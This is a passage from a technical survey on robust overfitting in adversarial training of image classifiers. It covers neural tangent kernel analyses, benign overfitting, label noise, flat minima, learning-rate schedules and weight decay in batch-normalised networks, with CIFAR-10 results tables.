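Fu and Wang (2023), in *Theoretical Analysis of Robust Overfitting for Wide DNNs*, argue that a long run of adversarial training can completely undo its own effect. They study networks whose layers are so wide that each weight barely moves during training. The network's output is then almost a linear function of its weights. A fixed matrix K, the neural tangent kernel, describes how a training step on one example changes the output on the others.

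With squared loss and no attack, the errors on the training examples after time t are

r(t) = e^(−Kt) r(0)

Fu and Wang's attack follows the gradient of the loss for a set time instead of staying inside a fixed budget. In a wide network, such an attack multiplies the error on example i by a factor cᵢ greater than 1. If the attack keeps the same strength throughout, the formula becomes

r(t) = e^(−KCt) r(0)

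where C is a diagonal matrix of the factors cᵢ. Each example in effect runs on its own clock, and the clock runs faster where the attack is stronger. Partway through training, the examples have progressed by different amounts and the network differs from an ordinary one. Given unlimited time, every error goes to zero whatever the clocks, and the network ends up exactly where ordinary training would have taken it. Fu and Wang call this degeneration, and they believe it is the main cause of robust overfitting.

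The result comes from two features of the model. First, the attack multiplies an existing error, so it has no effect on an example that the network already fits perfectly, whereas an attacker with a fixed budget could still change the answer. Second, Fu and Wang let the number of input features grow along with the layer widths, and in that limit the output's sensitivity to its input stays at its starting value. Adversarial training is meant to reduce that sensitivity, but here it can only change the order in which the network fits the same examples.

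The argument also requires small perturbations. If they are large, some errors may never disappear, and the network can then converge to a different solution from the ordinary one.

Fu and Wang do not analyse a penalty, but adding one to their equations is straightforward. Suppose a penalty (λ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖² pulls the weights back towards their starting values θ₀. Training then stops short of a perfect fit, at

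r = (λC⁻¹)(K + λC⁻¹)⁻¹ r(0)

With the penalty, the factors cᵢ no longer drop out, so adversarial training does not collapse into ordinary training. But the effective penalty on example i is λ/cᵢ, which is weakest where the attack is strongest. If K were 1 for a single example and λ were 0.1, ordinary training would leave 9.1% of the initial error, and an attack with cᵢ = 3 would leave 3.2%. In this model, the lasting effect of the attack is therefore a closer fit to the most heavily attacked examples, which is not guaranteed to make the network robust.

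To test whether the clocks matter, Fu and Wang built Adv-NTK, an algorithm that keeps the infinitely wide network but tunes each training example's clock to lower the robust loss on 2,000 held-out images. This is in effect early stopping with a separate stopping time for each example. The table gives robust accuracy under PGD, in per cent, for networks trained on 12,000 CIFAR-10 images. The fully connected networks have five layers, and the convolutional ones have five convolutional layers.

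| Network | Budget | Infinite width, ordinary training | Infinite width, Adv-NTK | Finite width, end of adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 4/255 | 16.2 | 29.0 | 28.7 |
| Fully connected | 8/255 | 4.7 | 21.9 | 21.1 |
| Convolutional | 4/255 | 8.0 | 30.5 | 20.1 |
| Convolutional | 8/255 | 1.7 | 23.5 | 11.1 |

Tuning the clocks made a large difference, which supports the idea that stopping in time preserves robustness. The last column gives less support to complete degeneration, because after 20,000 steps (about 213 epochs) the finite networks were still well above the level of ordinary training at infinite width. Rice and colleagues' networks also kept most of their robustness to the end of training. Real networks may drift towards the complete degeneration that the theory predicts, but they do not come close to it in runs of this length.

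The finite networks used weight decay of 0.0005, but in most cases their robust accuracy still rose quickly and then slowly declined. Their best checkpoints beat Adv-NTK, so finite networks gain some robustness in a way the linear approximation does not capture. Several deeper networks failed to train and scored exactly 10%, the accuracy of always giving the same answer.

### When memorising wrong labels does little harm

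Chen, Cao and Gu reached the opposite conclusion about unpenalised training. In their model, the two classes are clouds of points centred on μ and −μ, with independent noise in each of the d features. A small share η of the labels is wrong. An adversarially trained linear classifier eventually fits every training example under attack, including the mislabelled ones, yet its robust error on new data can come close to η. No classifier can be expected to do much better, because the same share of the test labels is wrong.

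For an ℓ2 attack, the robust error after unlimited training is at most

η + exp(−C₁(A − ε)²), with A = (‖μ‖² − 4ε‖μ‖) / ((C₂ + ε)√d)

where C₁ and C₂ are constants. A measures how well the classifier has picked up the real difference between the classes, and the second term almost vanishes if A is well above ε. At a finite number of steps, the bound contains a further correction that shrinks as training continues, so the guarantee improves with longer training.

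Chen and colleagues need several conditions:

- The number of features must exceed a constant times n² log n, and also a constant times n‖μ‖².
- The distance ‖μ‖ must grow faster than d^(1/4), but no faster than d^(1/2).
- The budget ε must stay below a constant and below the margin that separates the training examples.
- For attacks that spread over many features, ε must also shrink as d grows. Towards the ℓ∞ end of the range, it can be no larger than about ‖μ‖/d.

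The large number of features limits the damage from memorising, as it does in benign overfitting without an attacker. The noise in any two examples points in almost perpendicular directions, so the classifier can fit a wrong label along a direction that barely affects its predictions on new examples. An attacker can still push inputs along all of these directions, so the attack budget must stay moderate compared with the signal.

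Experiments with 50 training examples, a tenth of them mislabelled, agreed with the condition on the signal. When ‖μ‖ grew as d^0.3 or d^0.4, clean and robust error both fell towards 10% as the number of features increased. When it grew only as d^0.2, both errors first fell and then rose. Training error was zero in every case.

These results do not contradict those of Donhauser and colleagues, because the two settings differ in almost every respect that matters.

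| | Donhauser and colleagues (classification) | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Number of features | Proportional to n | Above n² log n |
| Signal | One feature, no stronger as d grows | Grows faster than d^(1/4) |
| Budget near the ℓ∞ end | Shrinks as 1/√d | Shrinks at least that fast |
| Wrong labels | None | A small share |
| Long training without a penalty | Worse than with a tuned penalty | Near-optimal |

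With 1,000 examples, the condition d > n² log n requires millions of features, while Donhauser and colleagues' simulations had 8,000. In their setting, the signal stays fixed as irrelevant features are added, so a classifier that spreads its weight across features becomes increasingly vulnerable to attack. In the other setting, the signal grows quickly enough to outweigh this effect.

For a linear classifier on CIFAR-10, n² is 2.5 billion but an image has only 3,072 numbers, so the guarantee is far from applying. A deep network computes many more features than 3,072, but the decline in robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 suggests that these features do not meet conditions like these either.

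*Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Wang, Zhang and Arora, 2024) later extended the finding of benign overfitting under attack from linear models to two-layer networks. The 2026 analysis of simplified vision transformers described earlier reaches a similar conclusion when the signal is strong enough and the perturbations are small enough. Both results, like the linear one, concern idealised data and moderate attacks. Together, the three show that a perfect fit under attack is not harmful in itself, and that the need for a penalty depends on the data and the threat as well as the model.

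### What a penalty costs, and which norm to penalise

A penalty that protects against attacks can reduce accuracy on clean data. In the noiseless regression table, the λ that was best for robust error always raised the clean error. With four features per example, the clean error rose from 0.750 to 0.817. *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (Hao and Zhang, 2024) proves a stronger conflict for linear regression with many more features than examples. Under its conditions, no single ridge parameter makes both the standard risk and the adversarial risk small. This rules out ridge alone as a substitute for adversarial training in that setting. Adversarial training itself might still do better, because the result covers models trained on clean data.

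Ridge is also only one possible penalty. In *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training*, Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues ask which norm of the weights to penalise when training a binary classifier under attack. They derive the trained classifier's exact behaviour in high dimensions for various attacks and norms, and give general bounds on its error. When data are scarce, the choice of norm matters more as the perturbations grow.

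One possible reason is that an ℓ∞ attacker exploits the dual norm of the weights, ℓ1, while ridge penalises their ℓ2 norm, which can stay small when a classifier spreads its weight over thousands of features. In the example with ten training points, a ridge-penalised classifier starts using the accidental feature once its weight on the real feature passes 1.15. With an ℓ1 penalty, this happens only at about 4.5, so the classifier can fit the real feature almost four times as strongly before it starts to memorise the odd example. As the penalty goes to zero, though, both classifiers end up in the same direction, (0.6, 0.8), so the ℓ1 penalty helps only if it is strong enough.

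## What does a deep network learn late in training that harms it?

In the linear examples, long training did harm by putting weight on an accidental feature to give one awkward training example a large margin. Something similar probably happens in deep networks, but they build their own features, so researchers have to infer from a network's errors what it has learned. They have proposed several explanations for the late decline, and most of the experiments fit more than one.

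### Patterns that predict the label but do not survive an attack

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance*, describe adversarial training as a game between a trainer, which updates the weights, and an attacker, which updates the images. They rely on a distinction between robust and non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues drew in 2019. For two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is any function g that turns an image into a number. It is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

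E[y · g(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

A useful feature is also robust if the agreement survives the worst permitted perturbation:

E[min_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} y · g(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A non-robust feature helps a classifier on ordinary images, but a small change to the image can make it misleading. Suppose most photos of cats contain a faint texture that raises some colour values by 2/255 and lowers others by the same amount. A classifier could use this texture to recognise cats, but an attacker who can change each value by up to 8/255 could replace it with the opposite texture at three times the strength. The shape of a cat's ears is a more robust feature because disguising it takes much larger changes.

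Attacks on training images do add such patterns. Wang and colleagues took perturbed images that a partly trained network misclassified, relabelled each with the class the network had predicted, and continued training on them without an attack. The network reached over 55% accuracy on ordinary test images, whereas training with random labels reduced accuracy to about 10%. A perturbed dog that the network classifies as a cat therefore tends to contain something that real cats share.

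### How memorising one attack could make the next one easier

While the learning rate stays at 0.1, the two sides reach a balance. Robust accuracy levels off on both training and test images, and the network goes on misclassifying many attacked training images. Wang and colleagues argue that cutting the rate upsets this balance as follows:

1. Before the cut, the attack adds a faint cat pattern to a training photo of a dog, and the network answers "cat".
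2. After the cut, smaller steps let the network bend its decision boundary around individual images, and it learns to answer "dog" for this one.
3. The perturbed photo still contains the cat pattern, so the network has learned to treat that pattern as evidence for "dog".
4. At test time, an attacker starts from a photo of a cat. Causing an error used to require a pattern from another class, but now more of the cat pattern can push the answer to "dog". Such a pattern should be easier to find when the starting image is already a cat.

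To check the second step, the researchers collected perturbed training images that the network misclassified at epoch 60 and tested checkpoints from epoch 150 onwards on them. The later networks classified fewer than 25% of these images correctly when the learning rate had not been cut, and most of them correctly when it had.

The fourth step implies that attacks made with late checkpoints should contain fewer features of the class they imitate. Wang and colleagues attacked test images using successively later checkpoints, then gave the successful attacks to the network from epoch 60. As the decline progressed, the epoch-60 network assigned fewer of these attacks to the class that the later checkpoint had wrongly predicted. This result is the most direct evidence for the proposed shortcut.

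A related prediction is that if the network often mistook attacked training images of dogs for cats before the cut, it should mistake more attacked test images of cats for dogs afterwards. Across pairs of classes, the correlation between the earlier training errors and the increase in the reverse test errors rose steadily after the cut, and it stayed near zero in a run without one. That control is weaker than it looks, because test errors hardly change without a cut, which leaves little to correlate.

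Errors also became more symmetric, with dogs mistaken for cats about as often as cats for dogs. A confusion matrix counts how often a classifier mistakes each class for each other class. The spectral norm of the difference between this matrix and its transpose fell from at least 350 before epoch 100 to at most 150 after epoch 200.

Wang and colleagues also added non-robust patterns to the training images, using changes of at most 4/255 that lowered the loss, and trained for ten more epochs from epoch 100. Stronger patterns reduced robust test accuracy more, and the effect was much larger when they had cut the learning rate.

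### Changing the balance

With the attack fixed at ε = 8/255, the researchers divided the learning rate at epoch 100 by factors from 1 (no cut) to 20. The decline grew steadily with the factor. When they varied the attack strength instead, from no attack to ε = 20/255, the decline grew up to about 10/255 and then shrank. They think a weak attack leaves few non-robust patterns to memorise, while a very strong one makes them too hard to memorise even at a low learning rate.

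If that is right, strengthening the attack after the cut should help. Raising the training budget from 8/255 to 16/255 at that point reduced the gap between best and final robust accuracy from 6.1 points to 1.1 for weight-averaged networks, measured by AutoAttack at 8/255. Final robust accuracy rose from 43.8% to 48.5%, but final clean accuracy fell from 84.9% to 73.1%. The same reasoning led to the training method ReBAT, which mainly restrains the trainer.

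The game explains why ordinary training is safe and why the learning rate matters so much. But nobody can measure the trainer's strength before a run, so the game does not predict how much the trainer must be restrained on a new dataset or network.

### Labels that no longer fit the image

In *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021) attribute the harm to the labels. Some images lie naturally close to a decision boundary, and a perturbation can make them ambiguous, but the training target still gives 100% probability to the original class, such as "dog". *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* similarly argues that an attack changes the true distribution of labels for an image while the assigned distribution stays the same. In both papers, the label may be correct for the original image and become noisy only when applied to the attacked one.

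Dong and colleagues first tested whether a network could memorise attacked images with random labels. They trained a Wide ResNet on randomly labelled CIFAR-10 images at ε = 8/255. With TRADES, robust training accuracy reached nearly 100%. Plain adversarial training failed to converge, although it fits the true labels almost perfectly.

TRADES can memorise random labels when plain adversarial training cannot because its loss includes a term for clean images. For about the first 25 epochs, TRADES fitted the random labels on clean images while robust accuracy hardly moved, and then it fitted the attacked images. Plain adversarial training has no clean term to fit first, and its gradient can jump by 2·L_z·ε, the same term that appears in the stability bounds, even when the weights barely change. Adding the clean loss and gradually phasing it out allowed plain adversarial training to memorise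 random labels too. Large networks therefore have ample capacity to memorise attacked images, though this does not prove that doing so makes them less robust.

Two observations by Dong and colleagues link memorisation to the decline. They saw no robust overfitting at small ε, where labels should still suit the perturbed images. They also found that largely the same images are difficult for different networks. When they ranked the training images by robust loss for two networks trained from different random starts, the rankings had a Kendall coefficient of 0.85, meaning that about 92% of all pairs were in the same order.

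Softer labels help, but how much depends on the softening method. Under AutoAttack, ordinary label smoothing reduced the best–final gap only from 5.9 points to 4.6. Pulling the prediction for each image towards a running average of the network's earlier predictions reduced it to 1.0. Label smoothing lowers the target confidence equally for every image, while the running average can keep confidence low for the difficult ones.

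*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) examines these images using 60 ResNet-18 networks, from six training methods with ten random starts each. At their best checkpoints, all 60 misclassified the same 5,217 CIFAR-10 training images under attack. For a much larger Wide ResNet, the number was 1,559. A network with enough capacity can therefore learn many of these images, so wrong labels cannot be the whole explanation.

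The paper's theory shows how a correct label can still do harm. In the theory, a two-layer network cannot represent the robust feature that identifies some of its training images. The network can still lower its loss on those difficult images by memorising their random noise, but the memorised noise eventually outweighs the feature it learned from the other images. A teacher that is uncertain about the difficult images removes the pressure to memorise their noise.

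Experiments with real images support this. The decline was milder when a network learned from the output probabilities of an earlier network's best checkpoint, and worse when it learned from those of that network's last, overfitted checkpoint. The choice of target probabilities therefore directly affects the decline.

However, the number of difficult images does not determine the size of the decline. In Wang and colleagues' runs of plain adversarial training, the AutoAttack gap was 5.2 points for a ResNet-18 and 6.1 for a large Wide ResNet, even though the Wide ResNet has far fewer difficult images. A larger network may memorise these images more thoroughly.

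The label account also needs an extra assumption to explain why the decline eases above 10/255, where labels should fit the perturbed images even less well. The most likely assumption is that strong attacks prevent the network from fitting those labels, which is close to Wang and colleagues' explanation. *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* interprets the decline as the first part of a double descent over time, which would mean that robustness eventually recovers. The 400- and 800-epoch runs described earlier show no sign of recovery.

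### Features that several classes share

Late training may also discard useful features. Wheels, for example, distinguish cars and trucks from the other eight classes of CIFAR-10, but a wheel raises the scores for both car and truck. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* proposes that a network learns such shared features early and drops them later, because training on the label "100% car" penalises any evidence for "truck".

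The paper measures how much classes share features in the last layer, where each class score is a weighted sum of features. For each class, it averages each feature's contribution to the correct class score over attacked test images. It then computes the cosine similarity between the resulting profiles for every pair of classes and adds up the positive values to get one number for the whole network. Each cell below gives this sum, then robust accuracy in per cent, for CIFAR-10.

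| Checkpoint | Trained at 8/255 | Trained at 12/255 | Trained at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch 10 | 16.7 / 36.9 | 15.6 / 29.8 | 14.4 / 23.8 |
| Best | 25.6 / 47.8 | 18.9 / 38.7 | 17.5 / 31.3 |
| Last | 9.0 / 42.5 | 8.7 / 34.1 | 8.4 / 28.1 |

Similarity rises until the best checkpoint and then falls sharply. At larger budgets the network learns fewer shared features, so it has fewer to lose, which may also explain the milder decline under very strong attacks. With distillation, similarity is about the same at the best and last checkpoints.

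But the table also shows that shared features alone are a poor gauge of robustness. At every budget, the last network is more robust than the one from epoch 10, even though its similarity is only a little over half as high.

A simple model shows why training might drop a feature that helps. It has three classes, each with one feature of its own, and each pair of classes shares another. All features have mean strength μ and standard deviation σ when present. Training maximises the average margin over the strongest rival under an ℓ∞ attack, with a ridge penalty. Solving the model shows that training keeps the class-specific features whenever ε < μ/2, but keeps the shared ones only when

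ε < ½ · (μ − σ/√π)

For μ = 1 and σ = 0.5, the limits are 0.50 and 0.36. Different shared features separate the true class from its two rivals, so the strongest rival is usually the one that happens to have weaker evidence against it. The paper proves that giving the shared features more weight, up to the weight of the class-specific ones, always increases robust accuracy. Minimising this robust loss can therefore discard a feature that would improve robust accuracy. Changing the ridge penalty does not help, because it scales both weights equally and leaves the limits unchanged.

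The model describes where training ends for a given ε, but it does not explain why a network would learn shared features first and drop them later. The evidence for that sequence still comes from the learning curves.

### Is a sharp minimum a cause or a symptom?

Another line of work looks at the loss around the trained weights rather than at what the network learns from its images. A minimum is sharp if the loss rises steeply when the weights move slightly. The best weights for new images differ a little from the best weights for the training images, so a sharp minimum should generalise worse than a flat one.

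Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, measured how much the robust loss rose when they perturbed the weights, both on average over random perturbations and in the worst case. They recomputed the attacks on the images after each perturbation, since old attacks would have underestimated the loss. They limited each layer's perturbation to a fraction of the size of its weights, up to 0.5 for random perturbations but around 0.005 for the worst case, because the loss rises so quickly in harmful directions.

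Both measures worsened as overfitting set in, so early stopping picked a flatter solution. Across many variants of adversarial training, flatter networks also tended to have lower robust loss on test images. In Dong and colleagues' experiments with random labels, flatness in the weights was more reliable than three other measures of complexity, two based on the size of the weights and one on the curvature of the loss with respect to the image. Those three sometimes made networks trained on random labels look simpler than properly trained ones.

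This evidence doesn't establish that sharpness causes the decline. A network that has become overconfident on its training images will have very high losses on some test images, and small changes in the weights may alter those losses a lot. Stutz and colleagues saw average robust test loss reach about 4, far above the 2.3 of a classifier that gives all ten labels equal probability. Label smoothing curbed the rise in loss much more than the rise in errors. Part of the link between flatness and robust loss may therefore reflect overconfidence. Training methods that flatten the minimum reduce the decline, but they also make the training images harder to fit, and that alone could explain the benefit.

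### How the learning rate limits sharpness

Xu and Zhang (2024), in *How Learning Dynamics Drive Adversarially Robust Generalization?*, connect flatness to the learning rate. In least squares, gradient descent with learning rate α settles only where the curvature is below 2/α, since larger steps overshoot by more each time. With momentum m, the limit becomes

2(1 + m)/α

Gradient descent with momentum m and learning rate η is stable only where the sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of the loss Hessian, is below 2(1 + m)/η. At the usual m = 0.9, this limit is 38 for a learning rate of 0.1, 380 for 0.01 and 3,800 for 0.001. The formula holds only where the loss is close to quadratic, but it suggests why a high learning rate keeps a network out of sharp regions and why lowering the rate lets it enter them.

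In Xu and Zhang's CIFAR-10 runs, the largest curvature of the loss stayed small until the first learning-rate cut. It then grew about fourfold between epochs 100 and 150, while the variance of the gradient noise (how gradients differ between batches) doubled. Curvature also rose in ordinary training at a learning rate of 0.01, but at 0.001 it fell almost to zero, while in adversarial training it stayed high and kept growing. Xu and Zhang argue that a very low robust loss requires high curvature in at least a few directions, so flattening every direction would hinder robustness.

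Their theory also covers the jump in accuracy just after the cut. Noise makes the weights jitter around the minimum, which raises the average loss in each direction by half of

αv / [(1 − m) · (2 − αs/(1 + m))]

where s is the curvature and v is the variance of the gradient noise. Cutting α by a factor of ten reduces this cost about tenfold at once. It then creeps up as v and s grow, in step with the decline. The size of the effect is less convincing. If the curvature remains well below its limit, doubling the noise brings the cost back to only about a fifth of its value before the cut.

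Curvature is also a problematic measure because it depends on the scale of the weights. When Stutz and colleagues doubled the scale of a trained network, its largest curvature fell from 1,990 to 505, and when they halved the scale, it rose to 7,936. Robustness did not change in either case. Some of the fourfold rise that Xu and Zhang report could therefore come simply from the weights shrinking.

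### A cut in the learning rate, or a low rate?

Wang and colleagues attribute the decline to cutting the learning rate. In one experiment they varied the timing of the cut, and the decline followed it each time. It never occurred in their runs without a cut. But Xiao and colleagues saw robust accuracy fall with the learning rate fixed at 0.01. Both groups trained the same type of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with weight decay of 0.0005, and both used attack steps of 2/255 at ε = 8/255. The clearest difference between their constant-rate runs is the learning rate they used.

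| Run | Learning rate | Late decline in robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 throughout, up to 1,000 epochs | No |
| Wang and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 0.1, cut to 0.01 and then 0.001 | Yes, after the first cut |
| Wang and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Cosine curve over 200 epochs | Yes, after about epoch 130 |
| Xiao and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 0.01 throughout | Yes |
| Rice and colleagues, SVHN | Starts at 0.01 | Yes, before any cut |

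The CIFAR-10 runs support what the SVHN runs suggested, that a low learning rate matters more than the cut that usually produces it. A cosine schedule that falls from 0.1 to zero over 200 epochs reaches about 0.027 by epoch 130 without any sudden change. This agrees with Rice and colleagues' finding that smoother schedules only make the decline smoother. There may also be no sharp threshold, since larger cuts made the decline steadily worse. The trainer–attacker account still holds with a small change: a low rate can make the trainer too strong from the start, even if the two were never balanced.

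The stability bounds for adversarial training fit these results badly. For convex losses, Xiao and colleagues' bound on the generalisation gap grows in proportion to the sum of the learning rates over all steps. Summed over epochs instead of steps, the learning rates in the standard schedule total 100 × 0.1 + 50 × 0.01 + 50 × 0.001 = 10.55. The first 100 epochs contribute 95% of that, yet the decline happens in the second 100. The 1,000-epoch run at a constant 0.1 has a sum of 100, more than nine times as large, and shows no decline.

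These runs show that the sum of the learning rates cannot explain when the decline happens. They do not refute the theorem, because an upper bound can be loose and still be true. The bound also multiplies that sum by constants for the steepness of the loss and the size of its kinks, and both could be larger in the sharp regions that training can enter at a low rate. The combined effect of those constants would have to increase more than tenfold for the bound to grow faster after a tenfold cut than before it, and none of these experiments measured whether it does.

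Holding the learning rate at 0.1 is itself a form of regularisation, since it limits how closely the network can fit its training images. But it also forgoes the jump to peak robust accuracy that the first learning rate cut produces. Keeping that gain through a long run requires another form of regularisation to limit memorisation while the learning rate is low.

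## Why are weight decay and simple augmentation not enough by themselves?

The usual first responses to overfitting are weight decay, which penalises large weights, and augmentation, which varies the training images. Both are very easy to add, and there was some reason to hope that they would help against an attacker. Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018), in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, argued that weight decay was a better defence than adversarial training. Their clearest evidence came from a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s. A one-step attack that could change each pixel by a quarter of its range had cut an earlier version's accuracy to 1%. With an ℓ2 penalty and a well-chosen starting point, accuracy under the same attack was 41%, and clean accuracy fell only from 98.4% to 96%.

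Regularisation has been less effective for deep networks under adversarial training. The standard CIFAR-10 runs that show robust overfitting already use a weight decay of 0.0005, so the question is whether stronger weight decay or a similar regulariser would stop the decline in robust test accuracy.

### Testing the standard remedies

Rice and colleagues tried five remedies on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 and ε = 8/255, and tuned the strength of each penalty and augmentation. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent.

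| Remedy | Best | Final | Best–final gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 penalty | 53.6 | 44.8 | 8.8 |
| ℓ1 penalty | 51.4 | 47.0 | 4.4 |
| Cutout | 53.3 | 51.2 | 2.1 |
| Mixup | 53.7 | 50.9 | 2.8 |
| Extra pseudo-labelled images | 59.8 | 52.9 | 6.9 |
| Early stopping on held-out images | 53.3 | 53.1 | 0.2 |

No remedy alone did better than early stopping. Adding an ℓ2 penalty, cutout or mixup to early stopping improved the best checkpoint by at most 0.4 points, which is less than the standard error of about 0.5 points on 10,000 test images.

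The ℓ2 figures are less certain than the rest. The main table in Rice and colleagues' preprint misprints the gap as 55.2, which is the final error rate, and the ICML version repeats the mistake. The preprint's appendix gives the correct gap, 8.8, but lists the final error as 51.4%, which would make the gap only 5.0. The 55.2% figure also appears in the text and in a caption, so it is probably right. Both versions give two values for the best λ, 0.005 and 0.05. These discrepancies don't change the comparison with early stopping, because even a final error of 51.4% would mean a robust accuracy of only 48.6%.

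Stronger penalties stopped the decline. With the ℓ1 penalty, the two smaller values of λ (0.000005 and 0.00005) led to robust overfitting. At 0.0005 and 0.005, training and test accuracy stayed nearly equal throughout, but both were much lower. With the ℓ2 penalty, accuracy likewise declined at the smaller values of λ, while the largest values, up to λ = 5, gave a stable but worse classifier. These are real examples of run C.

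Most of the values tested were a factor of ten apart, so a narrow useful range could have fallen between two of them, but a later search makes this less likely. *Improving Robustness with Adaptive Weight Decay* (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Ardekani, 2023) trained a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 with many fixed values of λ. Even with the best value, 0.00089, the robust loss on held-out images rose late in training. A larger λ removed the rise, but the network fitted its training images less well and was less robust.

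The two augmentations failed in different ways. Cutout masks a random square of each training image. Robust accuracy declined with squares of every width from 2 to 20 pixels, though less with larger ones. The best width, 14 pixels, hides up to a fifth of the image.

Mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels, came closer to working. Robust accuracy fluctuated a lot between epochs but tended to rise throughout the run, so much of the 2.8-point gap probably comes from picking the luckiest checkpoint. But the final model was less accurate on clean images, at 76.7% compared with 81.8% for early stopping.

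The run with extra images labelled by another classifier showed no severe decline either. It showed only the fluctuations between epochs mentioned earlier, which spanned almost ten points.

An ℓ2 penalty also failed to prevent catastrophic overfitting in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026), where networks trained with a one-step attack still lost their robustness late in training. Clipping unusually large weights helped for a while, but the collapse could return at any point.

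### Why the penalty does not make the loss strongly convex

The guarantee for unlimited training needs a strongly convex loss. A deep network's robust loss is at best weakly convex, so for weight decay to make it strongly convex, the coefficient λ would have to exceed the loss's sharpest downward curvature.

The cosine function, for which that curvature is 1, shows why this is a problem. If the loss is cos w and the penalty is (λ/2)w², then with λ = 0.1 the objective has four minima, at about ±2.85 and ±8.42. Two training runs that start on either side of zero can settle 5.7 apart, so the penalty does not guarantee stability. With λ = 1.1 the objective is strongly convex and the solution is stable, but the only minimum is at w = 0, where the loss is highest.

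Xiao and colleagues make the same point about weight decay in general. The penalty changes which weights are optimal, so its coefficient λ can't be too large, but a λ small enough to be acceptable may leave the objective non-convex. They also list weight decay among the methods that do not reduce robust overfitting in practice.

### What weight decay does in a normalised network

Most image classifiers have a further complication. Batch normalisation takes the output of a layer, subtracts its average over the batch and divides by its standard deviation. Multiplying the layer's weights w by a positive number α multiplies the output, its average and its standard deviation by α as well, so the normalised result stays the same. (Practical versions add a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero, which this argument ignores.) For the loss L as a function of that layer's weights,

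L(αw) = L(w)

A penalty on w therefore does not restrict what the layer can compute, because the layer can compute the same functions at any length of w. The penalty also cannot make the objective strongly convex, however large λ is. A strongly convex objective has exactly one minimum, but this one has none, because halving w always lowers the penalty without changing the loss.

Weight decay still affects training, through the size of the steps. *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization* (2017) made this argument, and it takes only a few lines for a single layer. Differentiating the equation above with respect to w gives

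∇L(αw) = ∇L(w)/α

so the gradient is larger when the weights are smaller. Differentiating with respect to α shows that the gradient is always perpendicular to w. Now write r for the length of w, and g for the gradient at the point of length 1 in the same direction. With learning rate η, one step of gradient descent with weight decay is

w ← (1 − ηλ)w − ηg/r

The network's output depends only on the direction of w. If w has length r, the step moves it perpendicular to itself by η‖g‖/r, which turns it by an angle of about η‖g‖/r². The effective learning rate is therefore η/r², and weight decay raises it by shrinking r.

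The length changes too. The two parts of the step are perpendicular, so Pythagoras's theorem gives

r² ← (1 − ηλ)²r² + η²‖g‖²/r²

Weight decay shortens the vector and the gradient step lengthens it. For small ηλ, the two effects balance when 2ηλr² = η²‖g‖²/r², or r⁴ = η‖g‖²/(2λ). Putting this into the formula for the angle gives a turn per step of

√(2ηλ)

The result no longer depends on the size of the gradient. *Spherical Motion Dynamics* (2020) gives the same expression for the effective learning rate at equilibrium. The table applies it to several settings, ignoring momentum.

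| Weight decay λ | Turn per step at η = 0.1 | At η = 0.01 | At η = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.57° | 0.18° | 0.06° |
| 0.005 | 1.8° | 0.57° | 0.18° |
| 0.05 | 5.7° | 1.8° | 0.57° |
| 0.5 | 18° | 5.7° | 1.8° |

Multiplying λ by ten has the same effect on how far a layer turns per step as multiplying the learning rate by ten. With λ = 0.5, a layer would still turn by 5.7° per step after the first cut in the learning rate, ten times as far as in a standard run before the cut. A layer that turns this much probably cannot settle on a good fit, which would explain why networks underfit under strong penalties even though the penalties don't limit which functions a layer can compute.

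The balance is only a guide to the typical size of the turn. Amin, Chang and Khanna (2026), in *When Does Scale-Invariant Optimization Become Unstable?*, derive an exact rule for each step and solve it completely for a simple normalised regression. In that model, the balance point is unstable when the learning rate and weight decay are constant, so the weights spiral away from it and the effective learning rate keeps fluctuating.

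### Evidence from ordinary training

Experiments with non-adversarial training support this account. In *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018) trained a ResNet on CIFAR-100, where weight decay raised accuracy from 73.6% to 77.7%. Applying it to every layer except the last, the only one without normalisation, gave most of the benefit, while applying it only to the last layer made almost no difference.

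They then trained a network without weight decay but, after every epoch, rescaled the weights of each normalised layer to the length they had in the network trained with weight decay. The rescaling changes only the effective learning rate, not the network's predictions, yet it closed almost the entire gap in accuracy. Without weight decay or rescaling, the weights grew and the effective learning rate fell tenfold in the first 50 epochs.

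*Weight-norm Criticality* (2026) reports that weight decay shrank the normalised layers of a small network much more than its output layer. According to *Rotational Equilibrium* (2023), Li and Arora proved in 2020 that an exponentially increasing learning rate can replace weight decay in normalised layers.

### How far this explains robust overfitting

As the previous section showed, the decline begins when the learning rate is low. A fixed weight decay penalty only partly offsets a cut in the learning rate. When the learning rate falls from 0.1 to 0.01, the effective rate immediately falls tenfold too. It then rises as the weights shrink, but settles at a level still lower than before the cut by a factor of √10, or about 3.2.

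Xu and Zhang measured a fourfold rise in curvature after the cut, and some of it could come from the weights shrinking. Curvature in a normalised layer is proportional to 1/r². If the size of g stays the same, r² is smaller by a factor of 3.2 at the new balance, which would raise the curvature 3.2 times and account for most of the rise.

The effective learning rate doesn't explain everything. According to the table, λ = 0.005 at a learning rate of 0.01 gives the same turn as the standard λ at 0.1, and Wang and colleagues saw no decline when they held the rate at 0.1. Yet Rice and colleagues still found robust overfitting at λ = 0.005. The slow recovery after each learning-rate cut may be part of the reason. The derivation also treats each layer separately, whereas in this type of ResNet many layers add their output to a running total before any normalisation. The last layer has no normalisation,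 so a penalty on its weights limits how confident the network can become.

### Adjusting the penalty during training

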